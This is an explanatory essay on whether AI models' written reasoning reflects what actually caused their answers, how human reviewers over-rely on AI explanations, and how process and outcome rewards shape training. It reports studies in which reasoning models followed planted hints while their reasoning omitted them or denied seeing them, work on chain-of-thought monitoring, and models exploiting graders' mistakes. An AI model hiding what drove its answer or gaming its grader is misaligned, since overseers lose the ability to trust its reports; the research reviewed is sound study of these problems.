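A lawyer who checks every step of Dana's memo and finds no fault knows that the argument supports the conclusion, but not that the AI reached the conclusion by that argument. Displayed reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates two properties of written reasoning: whether it contains enough information to yield the answer, and whether the answer depends on it, so that changing the reasoning changes the answer. Reasoning can have the first property without the second.

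The lawyer can mostly judge this memo by its stated argument, as courts judge an agency under *Chenery*, but to predict the next memo she needs to know what actually caused the AI's answer. Perhaps her request mentioned that the company believes the clause is enforceable, and this influenced the answer. The AI may then approve the next clause too, however many counties it covers. The cause can matter even for a single memo, because an AI that began with the answer the company wanted may have looked only for support. It would then be more likely to miss *Pell*, and its stated argument would not show this.

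### Adding a hint

One kind of experiment plants a known cause and looks for it in the written reasoning:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. They gave models examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern, or suggested an answer outright. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their explanations gave other reasons. In 2025 Anthropic tested *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. According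 to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that wrote that they saw no hints in the question but used them anyway.

Young repeated the experiment with twelve openly available reasoning models and 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a newer DeepSeek model. It depended on the hint and on how Young counted, but little on the model's size.

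| Hint | Acknowledged, by the stricter count | By the looser count |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

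In the stricter count, an AI judge decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The looser count accepted reasoning that contained certain keywords and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of AI judges. The gap between the two counts for the professor's opinion suggests that models often mentioned the professor and then argued as though the opinion had made no difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% on the stricter count, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The percentages are therefore not a general rate of faithfulness, although both studies found many answers influenced by something the reasoning didn't mention.

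The two hints with the lowest rates on the stricter count also most resemble ordinary legal work. Clients say what they hope to hear, and lawyers often continue a conversation after the AI has taken a position.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave something out and still be accurate about the rest. They worked mainly with small models that failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the affected answers. In many of their tests, replacing these explanations with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so some of the explanations had influenced the answer. They also found that part of a hint's effect can pass through text that never mentions it. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write a more favourable paragraph about territory, which might then lead it to its conclusion.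 The paragraph would be part of the cause, but a reader would not learn what had made it favourable.

Their other evidence is weaker. They generated many explanations for each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. With sixteen attempts and a professor's opinion, one model reached nearly 90%, though the others stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped with two less conversational hints. But if each explanation has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of sixteen does is

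1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

A lawyer who reads one memo would still miss the cause 87% of the time.

### Altering the written steps

The other main experiment changes the reasoning and keeps the question the same. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short, or inserted a mistake into it and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model may have reached it without using the written steps.

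The model's answer to one of their questions did depend on its written steps. In the question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its working. The model continued from the false figure and got 6%, which was not among the options, so it chose 4.67%.

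The results varied widely between subjects. On easy school science questions, the written reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time, and the model got 96% of the easiest set right with or without it. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. Rows of dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, so the benefit did not come merely from having more text to process. Rewording the steps made little difference, which suggests that the model was using their content rather than information encoded in the phrasing.

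Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a larger experiment of this kind, mainly on Gemma 2, a small Google model. They took answers the model had reached correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. For example, they changed a number or inserted a confident statement of the wrong answer.

| Questions | Gemma's usual accuracy | Wrong answers after a planted error |
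|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The school problems contained different kinds of planted error from the other two sets, so the table alone doesn't prove that difficulty caused the difference in results. Jia and Mu therefore also compared only the planted errors in numbers, which led to wrong answers in 3.9% of the school problems but 64.5% of the hard arithmetic problems. Gemma often fails at the hard problems, so some of those wrong answers might have occurred without the planted errors. But the continuations that ended in a wrong answer reused more of the planted wording than those that ignored the error, which suggests that the planted errors caused many of the failures.

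A right answer after a planted error is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored its written steps, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it without comment. Jia and Mu had an AI judge sort these cases under four sets of instructions, and the share it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%. A low rate of wrong answers therefore doesn't show that the written reasoning had no effect on the answers. A reasoning-trained model in the same experiment carried fewer of the planted errors into its answers, but it may have been better at catching them.

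An answer can also depend on written reasoning only because the model copies the conclusion. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested models on questions about documents. Keeping only the last line of a model's reasoning lowered accuracy by at most two points compared with keeping all of it, while removing only that line lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points. If the last line states the answer, a model can repeat it without using the argument above. Cutting off the end of a memo would likewise remove its conclusion along with its last few inferences.

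### Hard questions and easy ones

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, offers a different defence of written reasoning. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that reasoning can leave things out and still contain enough information for developers to monitor a model. It compares the reasoning to a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks needing planning or memory, rather than a story the model tells about itself. On this view, the hint experiments tested an unusually unfavourable case, because a model can follow a professor's opinion without working anything out and so has no need to write it down. The reasoning should reveal more when a task is too hard to do without it.

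In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing what a model had written so far with what was happening inside it. They trained a small program, called a probe, to predict the model's final answer from its internal signals. They also interrupted the model to make it answer immediately, and asked a second AI whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

On fairly easy exam questions, the probe could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer near the start, long before the text indicated one. On graduate-level science questions, the probe began near chance and improved at about the same pace as the AI reading the text. The difference in pace was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones, where zero means the two improved together. Stopping the models once the probe was confident removed up to 80% of the reasoning on the easy questions, but only 30%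 on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. So most of the text on the easy questions had little effect on the answer. The pattern was weaker in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, whose difference fell only from 0.435 to 0.227.

Models may rely more on their written steps when evidence conflicts, much as they do when a task is difficult. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps from models' reasoning about short invented texts, such as a film review that praised the story and condemned the acting. For three large models that mostly ignored their written steps on ordinary tasks, removing a step here changed the answer 28 to 35% of the time. Most removals still made no difference, but legal questions often have considerations on both sides, so the written steps may matter more there than in a test of recall.

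Broader evidence also suggests that written reasoning is informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested how well an AI monitor could infer facts about another model's behaviour, such as whether the model had relied on a hint or which method it had used to solve a maths problem. In almost every test, the monitor did much better when it had the model's reasoning than when it had only the actions and answers. Longer reasoning also tended to be more informative.

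One limit of the argument from hard tasks is that difficulty depends on the model. Lanham and colleagues found that on seven of eight tasks, writing out the reasoning changed a larger model's answer less often than a smaller model's. A memo that takes a lawyer a day may be easy for a leading model of late 2026, so the model's written reasoning could be less informative than the memo's difficulty for a person would suggest. These experiments did not test this on legal memos.

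A model can also need its written reasoning to reach an answer even when that reasoning is incorrect. In the solutions that Zheng and colleagues checked, right answers with a faulty step became more common as the problems got harder. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) also found invalid reasoning alongside right answers, in computer-generated school problems with a complete record of how each quantity depends on the others. When a necessary step is false and the answer is still right, the answer cannot have followed from the argument as written. The model must have been lucky, made a second error that cancelled the first, or done some of the reasoning without writing it down.

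### What users get to see

The experiments mostly examine a model's full reasoning, which users of commercial systems often cannot read. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, distinguishes the internal reasoning that the customer pays for from a short summary of it and from the final legal assessment. OpenAI never released the internal reasoning of its models used in the study, and the summary was often empty, so the study graded only the final assessment. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), a cheaper and less capable model typically writes the summary, and one summary of a maths solution covered only the formatting of the answer.

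The final answer usually reveals less than the full reasoning. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 93% and zero. So if the company's stated preference influenced Dana's memo, the lawyer is unlikely to find that out from the memo.

*How much does a reasoning summary reveal?* (Algaba, Carlon and colleagues, 2026) examined how much a summary helps someone judge whether an answer is correct. It is cited by Mobini and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.5's summaries could describe more checking without more of its references being real. Using five open models and three sets of test questions, the study compared judgments based on the response, a summary by the model, the full reasoning, and signals inside the model. When the original question was hidden, summaries provided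 most of the information that the full reasoning did for ranking answers by correctness, but they added little when the question was visible. A lawyer reviewing a memo knows what she asked, so her situation matches the second condition. However, the study measured whether summaries help to identify correct answers, and a summary that doesn't help with that could still describe the model's reasoning accurately.

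*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that the mere presence of a reasoning chain could mislead an AI judge, whether it was assessing its own answer or another model's. A company that has a second AI approve memos could test for this by having it judge some of them without the reasoning.

The lawyer can also ask the AI whether the company's preference affected its answer. OpenAI found that follow-up questions of this kind helped its monitor, but less so when the monitor saw only the reply and not the reasoning behind it. She can check more directly with a small hint experiment, submitting the same contract and facts first without the company's opinion and then with a note that the company hopes the clause is void. She should run each version several times, because an AI's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If the conclusion changes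 to match the note across those runs, she has found a cause that the memo did not mention.

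## Experiments on what human reviewers catch

The lawyer reviewing Dana's memo sees a conclusion, an argument for it and some citations. Any of these might make her more careful or more willing to agree. Accepting a wrong conclusion is called *overreliance*. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how explanations and sources affect overreliance, separately and together.

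Researchers recruited 308 American adults online and asked each of them eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", an invented AI system. The researchers had prepared these responses using ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, and half of the answers were wrong. Some responses came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

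| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without an explanation or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot group got wrong. The useful comparisons are therefore within each column. An explanation made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and raised agreement with right answers by six, although the rise was not statistically significant on its own. When Theta gave an explanation as well as sources, most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers disappeared.

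This doesn't mean that an AI should give sources and no explanation. Compared with both together, sources alone led to 8.7 more correct decisions per hundred wrong answers, but 6.5 fewer per hundred right ones. If people reacted in the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, the two formats would do equally well when

6.5*p* = 8.7(1 − *p*), or *p* ≈ 0.57,

where *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right. With a more accurate AI, people would get more questions right if they saw both. But a reviewer's job is to catch the errors that remain, and sources alone were better for that. Even then, people accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

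Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered yes, then gave populations of 213 million for the country and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. A reader could have found these contradictions without opening a source, but people still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions occurred on only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the gap.

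### How often people open a source

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one whenever they could. Overall, participants opened a source for about 26% of the answers that had sources.

People may check more when someone is watching. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, sixteen people used ChatGPT on a video call while thinking aloud, and they opened sources 64% of the time. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubles on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer at first, then checked the sources and noticed the mistake.

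In the main experiment, people who opened a source rejected 37.0% of wrong answers, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened a source still missed most wrong answers, and they spent an average of 2.11 minutes per question instead of 1.08. Careful people may be more likely both to open sources and to spot errors, so opening them may not have caused the whole difference. Theta's sources were all real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. The experiment therefore cannot show how people react to a real case that does not support the claim, which Magesh and colleagues call a misgrounded citation. Such citations could do harm even if nobody opens them, since several participants wrote that the presence of links alone made an answer more credible.

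Opening a source takes an extra minute per question, so the time needed to catch each additional error depends on how rare errors are. Suppose that opening a source really does help a reviewer catch 13 more of every hundred wrong answers. If half of all answers are wrong, as Theta's were, she meets a hundred wrong answers in 200 questions. Opening a source each time adds about three and a half hours, or 16 minutes for each additional error caught. If only 5% are wrong, she has to go through 2,000 questions, and each additional error takes about two hours and 40 minutes to catch. These times would be longer for a source like *Corbin*, which can't be read in the minute it takes to find a population figure on a web page.

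### Reasons for a judgment call

Unlike Theta's questions, many questions in expert work have no definite answer. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment, led by researchers at Harvard Business School, that compared the two kinds of question. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects that address social problems. The 228 evaluators were 72 experts (staff, judges and others connected with the organisation) and 156 students. They screened 48 real entries to a health equity competition, with a timer counting down two and a half minutes for each.

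Evaluators worked without AI, with a verdict from OpenAI's GPT-4, or with the verdict and a written rationale. They applied five criteria. MIT Solve's staff considered three factual, such as whether the project had at least a prototype, and two matters of judgment, such as whether the entry was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The table shows how often evaluators made the decision GPT-4 recommended. Those in the first column could not see its recommendation.

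| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of judgment | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The rationale made a clear difference only in the last row. An evaluator who doubts that a project has a prototype can look for one in the application, but can't look up whether an entry is good enough. The lawyer can't look up whether three counties is a reasonable territory for Dana's clause either, so a well-written paragraph about it might persuade the lawyer more than it should. The rationales affected these judgments similarly for experts and students.

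The evaluators may have been right to agree with GPT-4 more often. The study had no answer key, and the researchers had set GPT-4's threshold so that it would reject more than half of the entries, as the organisers wanted. But they compared the evaluators' choices with outside judges' ratings of quality. By that measure, evaluators who saw only GPT-4's verdict chose better projects than both those who worked without AI and those who also saw a rationale. A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports instead that both groups with AI did better than the group without it. In both versions, adding rationales to the verdicts increased agreement with GPT-4 but did not improve the choices.

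Marusich and Dhooghe (2026) found a similar result in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, an experiment on classification tasks that varied how persuasive the AI's written explanations were. The explanations led people to rely more on the AI's predictions, both right and wrong. People's decisions were not meaningfully more accurate than with the prediction alone, however persuasive the explanations were.

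### Doctors and lay people

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran similar experiments with the general public and with doctors. In the first, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of twelve skin photographs showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, which is a dangerous cancer. An AI also diagnosed each photograph, getting ten right and two wrong. The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, once they had the AI's help.

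| What came with the AI's diagnosis | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| A map of the areas that mattered most | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| A written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, they also produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the bare diagnosis. By the same calculation as for Theta, they beat the bare diagnosis whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. But that comparison treats all mistakes as equal, and missing a melanoma is much worse than sending someone with a harmless mole to the doctor.

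A version of GPT-4 that can read images wrote the explanations, which rarely contained invented details. A more common error was to treat an ambiguous feature as a sign of disease. One explanation cited the mismatch between the two halves of a spot, a recognised warning sign of melanoma, but the spot was an unusual harmless mole. A lay reader could look at the photograph and see roughly what the explanation described, but have no way of knowing that the conclusion did not follow.

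In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians saw photographs of a wider range of skin conditions and typed in up to three diagnoses for each. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. AI help raised that by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong suggestions hardly lowered their accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the doctors, but people who are right about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose, so this result is weaker evidence than it sounds. A comparison with 320 medical students is more convincing, because the students did the same task and relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong.

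The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, reports that the effect of fluent explanations fades sharply, "though not completely", with clinical training. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, clinicians did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. In the study's 2025 version, the bare prediction beat the written explanation by eight points, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Written explanations also brought the doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy, which matters because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can refer the patient to a specialist.

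Expertise seemed to help with skin conditions but not with competition entries. This may be because a doctor can compare an explanation with what she knows about the disease, while nobody has comparable knowledge of which early projects will succeed. Neither experiment involved lawyers, and the doctors had only a photograph, with no patient to examine and no medical history.

### Judging before the AI does

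Reviewers might be better at resisting an AI's wrong answer if they first reach their own conclusion. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 lay people in Spain, who each judged three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, agreeing with the witnesses in two cases and contradicting them in the third.

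Half of the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, and the other half judged it afterwards. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first gave the verdict the witnesses supported, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the rating first.

But the people who judged first then saw the AI's rating too and had to confirm or change it. Only 43.2% of them still gave the right verdict, compared with 34.2% of the other group when they confirmed or changed the rating, and the difference was not statistically significant. Few people in either group adopted the AI's view. Participants could choose a high, medium or low probability of guilt, and of the 150, 25 sided with the AI, 58 sided with the witnesses, and 67 chose "medium". Most of the wrong verdicts were therefore compromises between good evidence and the AI's incorrect rating.

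A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases gave much the same result. When all the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had not yet seen the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for people who had. Once everyone had seen the wrong ratings, about 30% of each group got all three of those cases right.

Xu and colleagues also varied the order, which made no difference to final accuracy for either the public or the doctors. Doctors who saw a written explanation before judging were more likely to be right only when the AI was right. The share of such doctors rose by 19 points, but the 153 doctors were split across eight conditions, so each had only about 19 people. HospiMedica reports a suggestion that software should make users commit to a view before showing them the AI's. This evidence suggests that this would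 protect users' first judgments better than their final decisions.

Agudo and colleagues propose instead that a person decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and someone else settle any disagreement. This keeps the reviewer from quietly compromising, because her original answer is on record. For Dana's memo, the lawyer would have to research the question before opening the AI's draft, which would use up most of the time the AI was meant to save. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that methods for making people think harder about AI advice often take longer or are less pleasant to use.

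### When an explanation is worth reading

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory of why explanations so often fail to improve decisions. The theory is that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, so spelling out the AI's reasoning is not enough. A line drawn through a maze is a good explanation because anyone can follow it and see whether it reaches the exit. Most tasks do not allow such easy verification, whatever form the explanation takes.

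The later experiments mostly fit this pattern. Theta's sources gave people something to check and reduced overreliance. Its explanations helped people reject a wrong answer mainly when the explanations contained a contradiction that a reader could spot. The rationales for judgment calls gave evaluators little to verify, and increased agreement without improving the choices. The skin experiment is harder to fit. Its similar photographs gave people something to compare, but wrong diagnoses lowered the public's accuracy slightly more with the photographs than without them. Someone who doesn't know which similarities matter can't verify much by comparing pictures, so whether an explanation makes an answer checkable also depends on the reader.

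Fok and Weld also distinguish two ways of judging reliance. Under an *outcome-graded* standard, accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake. Under a *strategy-graded* one, it may be reasonable if the person had good grounds to expect the AI to do better than she would. Nearly all the figures above are outcome-graded, so a participant who knew nothing about Brazil and trusted Theta counts as overreliant, although he could not have known that half of its answers were wrong.

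People may also skip a check because it isn't worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) treats overreliance as partly a strategic choice. In its experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard to do without them. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when people could earn a larger bonus for doing the task well. This would explain why so few people opened Theta's sources, since they earned $3.75 whatever they answered and checking doubled the time they spent.

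A lawyer has much more at stake. Suppose her time costs $300 an hour, so that an extra minute costs about $5. If 5% of answers are wrong and each check catches 13% more of the wrong ones, a check prevents an error with a probability of

0.05 × 0.13 ≈ 0.0065.

Checking is worthwhile if an error would cost more than about $800. A wrong answer about Dana's clause could easily cost more, so on this account the lawyer should check, even if checking a case takes several times as long as opening a web page.

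But people may not weigh the drawbacks and benefits well. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders, with an AI predicting which borrowers would default. The explanations could reveal that the AI penalised borrowers for being women or not being white. When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations looked purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden, which suggests that people preferred not to know what they were profiting from. In another experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these added to what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate.

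Higher stakes could therefore make some reviewers less willing to check the reasoning. A manager who wants Dana's clause enforced has a reason to read the memo's conclusion and skip its argument.

### Reviewing when errors are rare

The AI was wrong half the time in the experiment with Theta, a third of the time in the criminal cases and about a fifth of the time for skin conditions. Researchers choose such high rates because they need enough errors to measure. They need roughly a hundred errors to estimate a reviewer's catch rate to within about nine percentage points, and collecting that many would take 5,000 answers at an error rate of 2%.

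The high rates probably affect the results, though it is hard to say in which direction. Theta's users never learned whether an answer had been right, so they had no chance to become suspicious or complacent over their eight questions. A lawyer who has found nothing wrong in fifty memos has a good reason to read the next one faster. The criminal-case experiments imitated RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite a finding that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. The 3.2% does not measure overreliance, because it covers every prisoner, including the many whom the system may classify correctly, but it does suggest that officials override the system less readily in their daily work than volunteers did in the laboratory.

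The models are also old by late 2026 standards. GPT-4 wrote the competition rationales and the skin explanations, and Theta's responses date from mid-2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder to notice.

Participants also spent only a minute or two on each of Theta's answers, while an AI agent can work for hours. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists oversee such agents. These scientists may need to set limits before the agent starts, watch it while it works, and work out afterwards what it did. A small mistake can spread quickly across several systems and can alter data or delete files. An experiment in which people accept or reject one finished answer tests very little of this work.

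Lawmakers have nonetheless relied heavily on human reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot do so reliably. Green proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that the planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The European Union's AI Act is milder and will require providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers "remain aware" of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that this duty falls on providers, although the bias also depends on conditions at the organisations that use the systems. They add that a reviewer's over-reliance on an AI will be hard to prove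 when nobody knows what the right decision was.

An employer can get around that problem by planting memos with known faults among the real ones. The faults have to be rare, or reviewers will start to expect them. If a firm plants one in every fifty memos and its lawyers review a thousand a year, it will have only twenty planted faults to judge them by. If they catch six, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 54%.

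## Training experiments that reward the steps or the result

An AI that makes fewer errors leaves fewer for its reviewers to miss. How well it reasons depends partly on what its developers reward. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes many solutions to a problem. A program or another model scores them, and training makes the first model more likely to write solutions like the high-scoring ones.

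Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Through Execution*, give simple formulas for the two kinds of reward. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer:

R(outcome) = 1 if the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.

A process reward adds up a score for each step, judged in light of the steps before it:

R(process) = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T, where T is the number of steps.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, illustrate the scoring of steps with a school algebra problem. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The numerator is 14. Here is an invented solution that reaches 14 by making two mistakes:

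| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| 1. Call the numerator x. The denominator is then 3x − 7. | 1 |
| 2. x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 2(3x − 7). | 1 |
| 3. So 5x = 6x − 7, and x = 7. | 0 |
| 4. The fraction is 2/5, so the numerator is 2 × 7 = 14. | 0 |

The outcome reward is 1, the same as for a perfect solution. The process reward is 2, compared with 4 for a solution with four sound steps. Training on the outcome reward alone would reinforce the bad algebra in steps 3 and 4 as strongly as good algebra.

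Adding one point for each correct step would give a score of 10 to a solution with ten trivial true steps and one fatal error. Lightman and colleagues instead multiply the probabilities that each step is correct. Four steps at 95% each give a score of 0.81, but if two of them drop to 10%, the score falls below 0.01.

A process reward model learns from steps that people or other models have labelled. An outcome reward model learns to score whole solutions from examples labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. Developers can use either one to train a model or to choose the best of several finished solutions.

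### Similar answers, fewer faulty steps

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a language task, using school arithmetic problems. They trained one version of their model on its own solutions that reached the right answer, and another to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. Each version then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. For each system, annotators checked the steps in 200 solutions that had reached the right answer.

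| What the model trained on | How the final solution was picked | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
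| Its own solutions, chosen by an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The first two rows have almost the same share of wrong answers, but only about 61% of all solutions in the first row were sound from start to finish (0.765 × 0.802), compared with 69% in the second. The figures for faulty steps are noisy because annotators often disagreed. Still, the human solutions led to fewer faulty steps whether both annotators had to see an error (4.8%, compared with 7.9% in the first row) or one was enough (18.0%, compared with 31.7%).

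The last row is more surprising, because that system's outcome reward model had learned only from final answers, with no labels for steps. Rewarding the solutions it preferred still cut faulty steps from 12.4% to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues found that an outcome reward model's predictions matched human labels for steps 85% of the time, but matched the labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that the model came to imitate process feedback because recognising good steps was easier than working out the answer itself. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics.

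### Which outcome baseline is fair

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used a much more capable model, based on GPT-4, and harder problems from the MATH competition set. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, usually stopping at the first mistake. The researchers trained a process reward model on these labels and an outcome reward model on a separate set of solutions, which a program graded by their final answers. They used each reward model only to pick the best of many finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, and counted how often the pick had the right answer.

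The process reward model picked a right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, it picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

This comparison was not quite fair. The outcome reward model had about ten times as much training data, while the process reward model had trained mostly on wrong solutions that the researchers had selected for being convincing. So they ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model stood in for the human labellers. They trained three kinds of small judge on identical solutions and changed only the labels:

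- a label from the large model for each step;
- a single label from the large model for the whole solution;
- a single label for whether the final answer matched the answer key.

Judges trained on step labels did best, and those trained on the answer key did worst. Lightman and colleagues were unsure whether the answer key or the single label from the large model was the right baseline for outcome supervision. The answer key is the purer form of outcome supervision, but it approves right answers reached by wrong reasoning, a problem they thought the MATH set exaggerates. They preferred the large model's label and invited readers to decide for themselves.

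The large model's single label takes account of the reasoning, so its advantage over the answer key comes from rejecting bad arguments for right answers. Step labels have a further advantage because they show where a solution went wrong. For Dana's memo, the answer key seems the more realistic baseline. A court would either enforce her clause or not, so bad arguments will often reach the right answer.

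Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final answers between process and outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the amount of labelling, since Uesato's team had step labels for only 1,560 solutions. In the Lightman team's own data, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better when they added more step labels.

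### DeepSeek's two approaches

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported strong results from outcome rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for presenting its work in a set format. The model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

The DeepSeek team had also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for abandoning them. Individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define. They are also hard to check for correctness, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Finally, the model being trained learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, so developers have to keep retraining the grader.

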